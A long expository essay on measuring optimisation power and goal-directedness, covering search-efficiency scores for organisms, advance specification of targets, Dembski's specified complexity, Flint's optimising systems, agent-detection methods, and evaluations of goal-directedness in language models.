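*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) defines search efficiency, *K*, by dividing the amount of time, energy or another resource that a blind search would use by the amount the organism uses, then taking the base-10 logarithm. An organism that does only as well as a blind search has a *K* of 0, and each additional point means a tenfold increase in efficiency.

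One of the paper's examples is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. It covers 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, in roughly 100 seconds. The paper estimates how long random wandering would take by dividing the square of the distance by a measured rate of random movement, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster than random wandering and *K* is about 2.2. Another standard formula for random movement halves this time and lowers *K* to between 1.9 and 2.0, so the estimate is fairly stable as long as random wandering is the right comparison.

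But an oil droplet would score even higher than the amoeba. A droplet one millimetre across that moved only because water molecules jostled it would take about 7,000 years to drift one centimetre. If an acid gradient pulls it that far in a few minutes, its *K* is about 9. The droplet has none of the amoeba's machinery for sensing and crawling, but *K* measures only how much faster than random wandering each of them arrives. To show that the amoeba does more than follow a gradient, a tester would have to use gradient-following as the baseline.

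Their other, more surprising example is *Dugesia japonica*, a flatworm that can regrow its head. When researchers kept worms in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks certain channels in cell membranes, about 83 percent lost their heads within three days. By day 37, they had grown new heads that tolerated the barium. The activity of about 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences had changed in the new heads. The worms' ancestors are unlikely to have encountered barium chloride, so exposure to it seems a fair test of whether the animal can solve a new problem.

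To estimate how long blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten. A worm fragment contains around 100,000 stem cells, and if each tried a new combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take 1.9 × 10^20 years. The worm needs 37 days, which gives a *K* of about 21.

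Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, and in one respect it is, because they let the blind search choose from the 2,700 genes that responded rather than all 138,026. But nobody has shown that ten genes have to change together. If three were enough, there would be only 3.3 billion combinations, the stem cells could try them all in about 112 years, and *K* would be 3. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works and that cells can't build on partial improvements. If they can, a process with no foresight could find the answer much sooner. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that "K is only as good as the null model", meaning the baseline. We would learn more about the worm's abilities from an experiment that showed which of the 2,700 changes it needs than from the current *K* of 21.

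## Fixing the target before looking at the outcome

Every measure of success so far assumes that testers have already chosen an objective. Testers who choose it after seeing the outcome can give any process a high score, as with the shuffled pack of cards. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks how anyone could rule out that a mind wanted the exact sequence that thirty coin flips produced. If testers make that sequence the objective, the flips have an optimisation power of 30 bits. Any other sequence would have scored the same if testers had made it the objective instead.

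The remedy is *advance specification*, which means stating the objective before anyone sees the outcome and independently of it. If a magician writes down a sequence of 30 heads and tails, seals it in an envelope and then flips that sequence, the 30-bit match is evidence that something links the paper to the coin. Archaeologists and astronomers usually study outcomes that have already happened, so they need a substitute.

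### A goal for every behaviour

The coin problem extends to anything an agent might do, since every policy is the best way of reaching some goal, as Kosoy's measure had to allow for. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah constructs such a goal for any policy using a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. The function gives 1 to each action the policy would take in the circumstances and 0 to every other action. The policy then gets the highest possible score at every step, however senseless it is. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches, because its motors run off a random number generator. Even a robot that breaks down can get the highest score, since the function can give 1 for breaking down at that moment.

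AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that the observation that even a twitching robot maximises a utility function is older than Shah's use of it. Shah was answering an argument about dangerous AI, which held that a highly intelligent system must look like a utility maximiser and will therefore pursue goals. Since the twitching robot also looks like a utility maximiser, that conclusion does not follow without further facts about the system.

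In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that a utility function can be contrived to fit a robot that only twitches, but he thinks it still makes sense to call some systems goal-directed. One program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and pick the one that the contrived utility function favours. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. Fernandez calls a system goal-directed only if its goal gives the shortest or most efficient way of predicting it. This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for attributing a goal to a grandmaster but not to a coin that always lands heads.

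Shah replied that efficiency depends on who is predicting. Many people without technical training best predict what their laptops will do by treating them as if they had goals, but that is no reason to fear the laptops.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg made the comparison less dependent on the observer by calculating, for each path through a small simulated world, how probable it was that a simple mechanical rule rather than a goal-seeking agent had produced it. Their method classified running in circles as mechanical and heading straight for a particular zone as goal-directed. But an oil droplet in an acid gradient also heads straight for a particular place, so the method's reliability depends on which mechanical rules the comparison includes.

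### What a description costs

Description length also gives a way to penalize testers for choosing their target late. Suppose they agree beforehand on a language of zeros and ones in which no complete description is the beginning of a longer one. Such a language has room for two one-bit descriptions or four two-bit ones, but not both. In general, a description of *L* bits uses 1/2^*L* of the available space, so these fractions can't add up to more than one.

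Now let the testers look at the outcome, pick the most flattering target they can find and subtract the length of its description:

net score = optimisation power − length of the description in bits

A target with an *L*-bit description has a net score of at least *k* bits only if the baseline process has a chance of at most 1/2^(*L*+*k*) of hitting it. Added up over all possible descriptions, these chances come to at most 1/2^*k*. The baseline process therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting a net score of 10 bits or more, however thoroughly the testers search for a pattern after seeing the outcome.

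A typical random sequence of thirty flips has no description much shorter than itself, so its net score is about zero or below. Thirty heads should score higher, but the result depends on the description language. Spelling out "all heads" at five bits a character takes 45 bits, which is more than the 30 bits in the sequence. If the testers had agreed on a list of about a thousand striking patterns, identifying one would take 10 bits, the same correction as for a thousand tries. Thirty heads would then have a net score of 20 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a million. With a thousand heads, even spelling out the description leaves 955 bits. Switching between general-purpose languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, so the choice can change the result of a small experiment but hardly matters in a large one.

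An objective announced in advance can still be too detailed. Someone who knows a hillside well could calculate a boulder's path before releasing it and announce every bounce as the objective, and the boulder would succeed. The conjuror's arbitrary sequence doesn't have this problem, because nobody can predict a fair coin. A detailed objective can also give away the answer. "Reach the food" requires a creature to find the route, but adding "by turning left, left and then right" turns the task into a test of following directions.

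Testers should state the target in advance and keep its description short. If the outcome has already happened, they have to rely on shortness alone and subtract the description's length from the score.

### Rocks and waterfalls that compute

Choosing the target afterwards causes the same problem when people ask what a physical object computes. In *computation implementation cognition*, Shagrir traces the best-known version of this problem to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system carries out every program of a certain simple kind. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

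A waterfall illustrates the argument. The state of the water at the top determines its state at the bottom, and if the laws of physics are reversible, different starting states lead to different final states. Suppose an observer numbers a thousand starting states from 1 to 1,000. The final states have no numbers yet, so the observer can choose any rule and label each final state with the rule's answer for the starting state that led to it. The waterfall now "computes" the rule, which could be part of a program for factoring numbers or playing chess. Searle concluded that everything has "some description under which it behaves as if it were intelligent", and that intelligent behaviour in this sense has no psychological importance.

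Writing out the order of a thousand labels generally takes about 8,530 bits, the same number as writing out the rule, so the observer has put the whole computation into the labels.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson makes the point for problems too large for anyone to write out such a list. To get chess moves out of a waterfall, a player would need one quick procedure to turn a position into a starting state and another to read a good move from the final state. Aaronson conjectures that any program that plays chess with the help of a waterfall could play equally well without it, using about the same time and memory. A proof would need detailed knowledge of waterfalls, but the conjecture is hard to doubt. He adds that defining any problem involves assuming how the question and answer are written down. For example, factoring a number is trivial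 if the number is given as a list of its prime factors.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) concludes from this reply that the translation must work in a system too weak to solve either problem by itself. Complexity theorists take the same precaution when they define the hardest problems that computers can solve quickly. They allow only translators weaker than a quick computer, because a translator with that much power could solve the problem itself, and almost every one of these problems would then count as the hardest.

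*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) rejects Putnam's argument for another reason. Chalmers argues that an object carries out a program only if it would also have gone through the right states in circumstances that never arose. Labels fitted to a single run of events don't guarantee that it would have.

Human interpreters can do a test subject's work in the same way. In *facilitated communication*, a helper supports the hand of a disabled person who cannot speak, so that the person can type. Some of the messages were eloquent. In controlled tests in the early 1990s, researchers showed the helper one picture and the disabled person another. When the typed word matched a picture, it was the one the helper had seen.

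### A machine with an unknown purpose

An explorer on another planet may have no target to state. Yudkowsky imagines such an explorer finding a gleaming metal machine, with gears that mesh perfectly and cables that carry large currents without resistance at high temperatures. The explorer doesn't know what the machine is for, but it seems obvious that something designed it.

His explanation is that the parts solve problems common to many different goals. *Optimization* describes the cables as an excellent way of moving electricity from a central source to a distant place, whatever the electricity does when it arrives. Gears transmit force, whereas most randomly shaped pieces of metal would jam or fly apart if they turned against each other. Hard metal keeps its shape, which suits any goal that stays the same from day to day. "Transmit force" and "carry current with little loss" are short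 descriptions that engineers had long before the explorer landed, so the explorer had, in effect, specified these targets in advance.

A reader objected that without a narrow idea of what minds might want, any behaviour could count as optimising something. Yudkowsky answered that most things worth calling optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than anyone watches them. An observer can therefore guess the goal from some of the evidence and test the guess on the rest. If aliens make cheesecakes in the first ten places the explorer visits, the explorer can specify before visiting the eleventh that they will be making cheesecakes there too. The method fails for a mind whose goals change at random from moment to moment, but such a mind could not achieve much.

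Several commenters thought that Yudkowsky came close to repeating the argument from design. The clergyman William Paley published its best-known form in 1802, arguing that a watch found on a heath must have had a maker, and so must living things, with their many fitted parts. Yudkowsky answers that Paley's successors were right that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit, but that they left out natural selection, which keeps useful accidents and builds on them.

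This answer weakens the alien machine example. Young planthoppers, small jumping insects, have toothed gears at the tops of their hind legs that make both legs push off together. Biologists published the discovery in 2013, five years after Yudkowsky wrote about the machine. Meshing gears are therefore evidence of optimisation but not necessarily of an engineer, since natural selection can also produce them. The explorer would learn more from a part that evolution is unlikely to reach in small useful steps, or from a material that no living thing on the planet could make.

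A commenter compares two simpler objects to show which kind of improbability matters. Describing a pile of mud down to every grain would take an enormous amount of information, but any other pile of mud would have seemed just as ordinary. One sentence is enough to describe a grain of salt in the shape of a regular dodecahedron. Salt's atoms sit in a repeating cubic lattice, which rules out the dodecahedron's fivefold symmetry, so the grain cannot have grown into that shape and somebody must have cut it.

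### Dembski's specified complexity

William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, tried to turn such judgements into a formal test. In *The Design Inference* (1998), he proposed that an investigator first ask whether a natural regularity made an event likely, and then whether chance could reasonably account for it. If neither explains the event and it matches a *specification*, the investigator infers design. A specification is a pattern that somebody could have worked out from independent knowledge without seeing the event, and Dembski uses it in place of a target fixed in advance. He calls the combination of improbability and specification "specified complexity".

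Dembski's strictest threshold is one chance in 10^150, or about 500 bits. He got this number by multiplying 10^80 particles in the observable universe by 10^45 possible changes per second and by 10^25 seconds, which is far longer than the universe has existed. An event that improbable should not have happened by chance anywhere in the universe.

One of his examples is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who drew lots to decide which party came first on the ballot. The Democrats came first 40 times out of 41. If the draws were fair, the probability of their coming first at least 40 times would be about 1 in 52 billion, or 35.6 bits. That is far below the universal threshold but enough for a single county. "The clerk's own party comes first" is a short description that anyone could have written down before the draws. The example also works because everyone knows how a fair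 draw behaves.

Dembski's main biological example is the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria swim with. He calculated its improbability largely as if its proteins had come together at random. Biologists think instead that it developed from simpler structures with other uses, and nobody can put a probability on all the routes by which natural selection might have produced it.

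The biologist Wesley Elsberry and the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit found that Dembski switches between two ways of calculating probability. If he knows an object's history, he uses the probabilities of the process that produced it, but if he doesn't, he often treats all arrangements as equally likely. An object can then seem improbable only because its history is unknown. Another of his examples is the radio signal in the film *Contact*, which transmits the prime numbers from 2 to 101 in 1,186 symbols, including the pauses between numbers. The signal scores 1,186 bits when compared with coin flips. As with the ten million identical bits, the score falls to a few hundred at most when the comparison is with random short programs. Elsberry and Shallit proposed a measure based on program length, and noted that a high score would suggest a simple computational process, which need not be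 intelligent.

In a 1999 review of Dembski's book, the philosophers Branden Fitelson, Christopher Stephens and Elliott Sober objected that the test requires an investigator to eliminate every natural explanation, and therefore to know what each one predicts, including those nobody has thought of. Before Kuroda's work in 1956, a physicist applying the test to Oklo's natural reactor could have inferred that an engineer built it. They also objected that the test ignores how probable the outcome would be if someone had designed it. Calculating the likelihood ratio requires that probability, which depends on what the designer wants and can do. People know what a Democratic clerk might want from a ballot, but they don't know this kind of thing about an unspecified designer of bacteria.

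Both objections seem right, and they imply that specified complexity adds little to existing measures. If investigators know the baseline process, they can calculate the optimisation power and subtract the length of the description. Otherwise, no threshold can make up for not knowing the probabilities.

### Questions put before the answers exist

In *Detecting Intelligence*, Montañez argues that people who reject design inferences as unscientific must also give up the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. The judge has only the words to go on, so the verdict can't contain more information about the sender than the words do. Montañez sees no principled reason why words alone could reveal a mind but other objects of unknown origin could not. He adds that nature has convinced observers of a designing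 mind since at least the time of Cicero, which would count as a pass by the test's logic.

In a Turing test, the judge asks each question before the answer exists, so the question specifies in advance what would count as a relevant reply. A finished object has not been tested against a target that the observer chose before it was made.

Montañez replies to this objection that organisms also cope with new challenges, and that a chatbot can ignore the questions it is asked. When asked why birds suddenly appear, the program Eugene Goostman answered that it was because two plus two is five. But this example supports the objection, because the judge could recognise the failure only by comparing the answer with the question. The distress call is a stronger example, since it is a one-way message that people rightly take as a sign of intelligence, though its listeners already know that ships carry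 people and what those people would want to say. Montañez concedes that if questioning is essential, the equivalence shrinks to a "mere uncanny similarity".

### A smiley face across the whole grid

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint has proposed an objective in Conway's Game of Life that anyone can state in one sentence before the process starts. On a grid of 10^30 by 10^30 cells, a player sets the cells in one 10^20 by 10^20 corner, which is one part in 10^20 of the area. All the other cells start in random states that the player can't see. The player's goal is to make the whole grid look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after 10^60 steps.

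Flint wanted to define AI by its effects, as something that starts small and comes to determine the state of a much larger region. Influencing a large region is too weak an objective, because a supernova does that too. It can scatter matter across light years, but it can't arrange that matter in the shape of a face. Flint therefore asks for the power to produce an arbitrary shape with a short description. Requiring an arbitrary shape rules out processes that can only make what physics would have made anyway. The description must be short because the player can't reach nearly all of the grid's 2^(10^60) possible states. The player's corner has just 10^40 cells, which allows only 2^(10^40) starting patterns for any given surroundings.

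One reader found that every pattern would fail in some surroundings. If the opposite corner held the same pattern rotated by a half-turn, and the rest of the grid were empty, the grid would always look the same after a half-turn. It could therefore never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Flint changed the objective to require that the pattern succeed in at least 99 percent of random surroundings.

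It is hard to see how to build such a pattern. A random field soon settles into "ash", scattered small shapes that stay still or blink, and most machines in Life break down when a stray cell touches them. By October 2021, hobbyists had made enough progress on clearing ash that one participant in the discussion thought a very slow face-drawing machine might work more than 99 percent of the time.

Flint conjectured that any successful pattern would have to perceive, think and act in a recognisably AI-like way. A commenter who had worked on clearing ash disagreed, arguing that a random field looks much the same everywhere, so one method of clearing it would work across the whole grid. Finding that method might take great intelligence, but whoever found it could build it into the corner as a fixed routine. The commenter distinguished the "outer intelligence" needed to create a device from the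 "inner intelligence" the device shows in responding to new situations. The face would then be good evidence of the designer's intelligence but very little evidence of the device's.

Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet rearranging the cosmos from a small start seems to need something like an AI. The commenter answered that matter is spread evenly only at the largest scales. At smaller scales, the universe contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with such variety. Random Life has little variety at scales between the small debris and the uniform whole.

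The commenter seems to have the stronger argument, which affects when a tester should announce the target. Announcing it before the outcome prevents the tester from fitting the target to the result. But a designer who knows the target before building the device can build in the answer. Suppose the tester waits until the designer has sealed the corner, then picks one of 1,024 pictures at random and gives the device a 10-bit code for it. A device that can draw only a smiley face will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts.

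A device that clears ash by a fixed routine and then draws whatever picture it receives, as a printer does, would still pass. Another reader suggested that an AI should have to reach such an objective while learning the rules of the grid or finding patterns in how the random cells start out. A designer could still supply a good method of learning, but the device would have to do the learning itself.

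## Changing the obstacles to see whether the behaviour adapts

A tester who picks the goal after the designer has sealed a device learns whether the device can reach more than one goal. A tester can also keep the goal the same and change the obstacles. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. With nothing in between, both move in a straight line. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path, which leads to the magnet only if nothing blocks it, while Romeo has a fixed goal and can vary his path indefinitely.

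In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle asked how an onlooker could tell whether a marksman who hits the bull's-eye is skilled or lucky. One shot isn't enough to tell. A skilled marksman will hit the centre or come close again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. If a shot goes wide, the next few will probably get closer to the centre.

Behaviour is *goal-directed* if it changes its means when conditions change, so that it still reaches the same end. We can test for this by keeping the objective fixed, changing the conditions and seeing whether the means change too.

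The change has to be one that would defeat the baseline process. Suppose the baseline is a rifle that somebody aimed once and clamped to a bench. It always hits in still air but hits only one time in fifty after the wind changes. A good marksman hits nine times in ten in still air and six times in ten in the wind. A hit in still air is therefore slight evidence for the clamped rifle, but a hit in the wind favours the marksman by 30 to 1.

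### Feedback and recovery

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to describe purpose without mentioning minds. They concentrated on *feedback*, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way. A homing torpedo keeps steering towards its target in this way, but a striking snake does not, because the strike is over too quickly for any correction. As an example of feedback going wrong, they described patients with damage to the cerebellum who, when lifting a glass of water, overshoot in one direction and then the other until the water spills.

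The philosopher Israel Scheffler later objected that a cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is plainly after a mouse, even though no signals come from the goal. Changing the conditions works better as a test in this case, since a tester can let a mouse run past behind the cat and see how the cat responds.

In 2020 Alex Flint defined an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small *target set* of states from anywhere in a larger *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way. Flint counts everything involved as one system, so a building site includes the builders. If someone pulls down a wall overnight, the builders put it back, and the site still ends up with a house that matches the plans. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

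One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce (*x*² − 2)². With a suitable step size, the estimate goes from 1 to 1.2 and then 1.33. If someone then overwrites it with 1.9, the next values are 1.29 and 1.38, and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. But overwriting the estimate with −1 makes the program settle at −1.414, because −1 is outside the basin that leads to the positive root.

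A ball in a bowl also meets the definition, because it ends up at the bottom wherever someone puts it and however often they nudge it. Flint accepts this as a weak case and grades systems by the range of disturbances they can overcome. A barrier on the slope, like James's wall, will stop a ball, but not a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, because the robot can lift the ball over. Flint also asks how easily someone could redirect the system. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory would give it a new destination, whereas no tiny change to the ball would make it roll somewhere else.

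Readers found other awkward cases. A metal bar that is hot at one end passes the test because it settles to an even temperature from almost any starting point. A program that solves an equation by algebra in a single step seems to fail, even though it finds the best answer, because it has no intermediate state to disturb. An observer can also make any basin look larger by describing the system with extra, irrelevant variables that it always resets to zero.

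The systems theorist Francis Heylighen excludes the ball and the bar by requiring the target to be far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which a system left to itself stops changing. A mammal meets this requirement because it has to burn food to stay warm, whereas a ball needs no energy to stay at the bottom of a bowl. Some mindless systems also meet it, such as a candle flame, which consumes fuel, is far from equilibrium and regains its shape after a draught.

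Some simulated patterns recover in ways that look much more like animal behaviour. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied four moving patterns in Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life in which cells take any value between 0 and 1. They blanked out parts of the grid, so that nearby cells received no information from them, and started each pattern in 360 directions in ten layouts. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blank regions, although nobody had designed a mechanism for this.

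The team then blanked out small patches of the patterns themselves. A patch on the right flank generally turned the pattern left, and one on the left flank turned it right. Large turns happened only when the disturbance badly distorted the pattern, often almost destroying it. Cool and colleagues explain that the rules restore a pattern's shape but not its original heading, so it can recover while facing another way. Avoidance is then a by-product of regaining the shape. Recovery alone can't distinguish such a pattern from an animal that turns because of what lies ahead.

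### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting the same movements. A *device* description is a rule that links each situation to an action. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts the actions that lead to it most efficiently, with some allowance for mistakes. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

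probability of an agent = P(moves, if an agent) ÷ [P(moves, if an agent) + P(moves, if a device)]

In their simulated grid, an object moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device can respond only to its last move and to the kind of cell ahead in that direction.

Suppose the object travels along a narrow corridor and reaches a balloon in ten moves, with the other three balloons behind its starting point. If it is an agent heading for that balloon, only one move is best at each step. The tester doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes, so the method averages (1 − ε)^10 over all error rates ε from 0 to 1, which gives 1/11. Each balloon has a 1 in 4 chance of being the goal, so the ten moves have a probability of about 1/44.

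For a device, the probability of each move depends on what the object did when it was in the same situation before:

(times it made this move in this situation + 1) ÷ (times it was in this situation + 4)

If the corridor runs straight to the right, the object faces an empty cell nine times and moves right each time. The probability of this is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × ... × 9/12 = 1/220. Facing the balloon is a new situation, so the last move has a probability of 1/4.

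Suppose a block stands in the way, and the corridor runs two cells right, two up, two right, two down and two right. The agent's probability is unchanged, because the best move is still the only good one at each step. The device does far worse because it meets seven kinds of situation instead of two. When it is moving right and comes to a wall, it has to go up the first time and down the second, which no fixed response can do.

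| Corridor | Probability if a device | Probability if an agent | Agent against device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, ten moves | 1 in 880 | 1 in 44 | 20 to 1 |
| Round the block, ten moves | 1 in 409,600 | 1 in 44 | about 9,300 to 1 |

The detour makes the evidence for a goal several hundred times stronger, even though the object reaches the same balloon in the same number of moves.

Orseau and colleagues found similar patterns on a larger grid. One object took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, but its route was so hard to produce with simple responses that the odds still favoured the agent description by nearly 100,000 to 1. Another object followed the walls, and the rule "turn right at a wall" predicted its path better than the desire to avoid walls that an onlooker might attribute to it.

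The result also depends on what the tester allows an agent to do. One object headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. The method classified it as a device until the team allowed agents to change goals occasionally, which made the agent description overwhelmingly more likely. The method also rated random moves as 92 percent likely to come from a device, but only because it has no third option for behaviour that neither description predicts well.

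### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a method based only on what a system did might mistake this rock for an agent. Testing with a wider pipe would reveal the mistake, because the rock would stay the same size and let water past. The paper defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects on the world.

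They illustrate this with a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and there is a 90 percent chance that cheese is on the right. Stepping right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and stepping left gets it 30 percent of the time. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, the mouse should step left. It should also step left if they keep the cheese's original odds but make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four.

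Changing the ice is a more revealing test than moving the cheese. A mouse that habitually steps towards wherever the cheese usually is would cope when the cheese moved, but it would fail on the altered ice, where it has to step away from the cheese to reach it. The mouse needs enough trials to discover each change, since even a clever animal can't adapt to a change it has no way of knowing about.

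Experimenters can also find out what the mouse values for its own sake by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice, so if it keeps adjusting, it must care about its position for some other reason.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must always choose the best action under whatever rules apply, and must break ties consistently. Only an agent's decisions may adapt for the sake of later effects. Experimenters must also be able to set the relations between variables however they like, which is realistic for a computer simulation, but seldom for an animal and almost never for an archaeological site.

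Surprisingly, a thermostat is not an agent by this definition. It copes with an open window, but if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on whenever the room is too cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Most AI systems trained by trial and error are similar once training stops. Training in a changed world would have produced different behaviour, but the finished system generally won't adapt by itself. As with the pattern that draws a smiley face, whatever made the device may be what adapts, rather than the device itself.

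MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no verdict with a score. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice. Because real agents are imperfect, they work out, for each possible level of success, the most random behaviour that would achieve it. They then use whichever of these predicts the system best. The most random behaviour has *maximum entropy*, which gives the measure its name. For a single choice between equally available actions, the score in bits is

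average of log₂ (predicted probability of the action taken) + log₂ (number of actions)

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can smell it goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese's side a probability of 80 percent, which scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its failures are just as unlikely to be accidental.

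In another experiment, MacDermott's team made a goal easier by enlarging it from one square of a grid to as many as four. The best possible behaviour then scored lower, because more ways of moving would succeed without aiming at the goal. An observer who didn't know the official goal could still find strong evidence for a narrower goal, since the simulated traveller always headed for the nearest target square.

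To compute the score, the tester has to run other behaviours in the same environment and choose which outcomes might count as goals. If those outcomes include the system's own actions, every completely predictable system gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah could construct a goal for a robot that only twitches. The score also covers only the conditions tested. An iron filing that moved left or right towards a magnet would score a full bit, just like the perfect mouse, as long as no card blocked its path. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton's team might separate true goals from ones that only fit the usual conditions.

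### Language models with blocks and keys

When a creature fails to get round a wall, it may not be pursuing what lies beyond, or it may simply be unable to climb. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They measured how far a model uses the abilities it has:

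score = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to choose two simulated blocks to build the tallest possible tower. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. The model could take any number of measurements. With five blocks to choose from, the second tallest is on average 0.83 centimetres taller than the third, which is about the typical error of a single measurement at that height. Averaging nine measurements would cut the error to a third.

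To find out how well a model could measure, the team separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated building 10,000 towers, choosing the blocks with errors of that size. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two of five make 17.5. If a model's measuring ability would let it average 17.3 centimetres, 2.3 more than random, but its towers averaged 16.5, only 1.5 more, it would score 1.5 ÷ 2.3, or 0.65.

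The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

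In a harder task, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height while a fifth of their actions were replaced at random and a fifth of the status messages included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when it had nothing else to do, but it did no better than the others on the whole task, so its score relative to its abilities was lower.

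Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results in the measuring task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

A low score has more than one explanation, though. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks, and acknowledge that training may have taught models to keep their answers short. A model that measures only once may be trying to keep its answer short as well as to maximise height. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. All eight models tested are now well behind the best ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

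In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to cross 300 grids of different sizes and wall densities, ten times each. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest. It also fell from 100 percent on grids with no walls to 66.6 percent in full mazes.

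The team then reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped rows with columns and the start with the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. A habit such as drifting to the right would have helped in some versions and hurt in others.

Keys had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the team removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of its moves off the shortest path, 75 percent went towards the key. In another grid, where two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the useless key 67.3 percent of the time. The fall from 100 to 17 percent is good evidence that the model collects keys mainly to open doors. The remaining 17 percent suggests some tendency to collect keys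 regardless of their use, which the team thinks may come from the way keys work in games.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a map of the grid inside the model. They trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it started reasoning, and the reconstruction got about 70 percent of the cells right. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so some errors may come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But on an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead closer to any given point, so some wrong moves would be right by chance even on a poor map. Altering the activity in a single layer of the model didn't change its moves, so it's unclear whether the model uses the map.

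### How much depends on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, mainly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. An observer can always add another condition to the goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit the goal with or without it.

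Other agents make the problem harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one turns away, the other has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and simpler methods work only by ignoring the influence of other agents.

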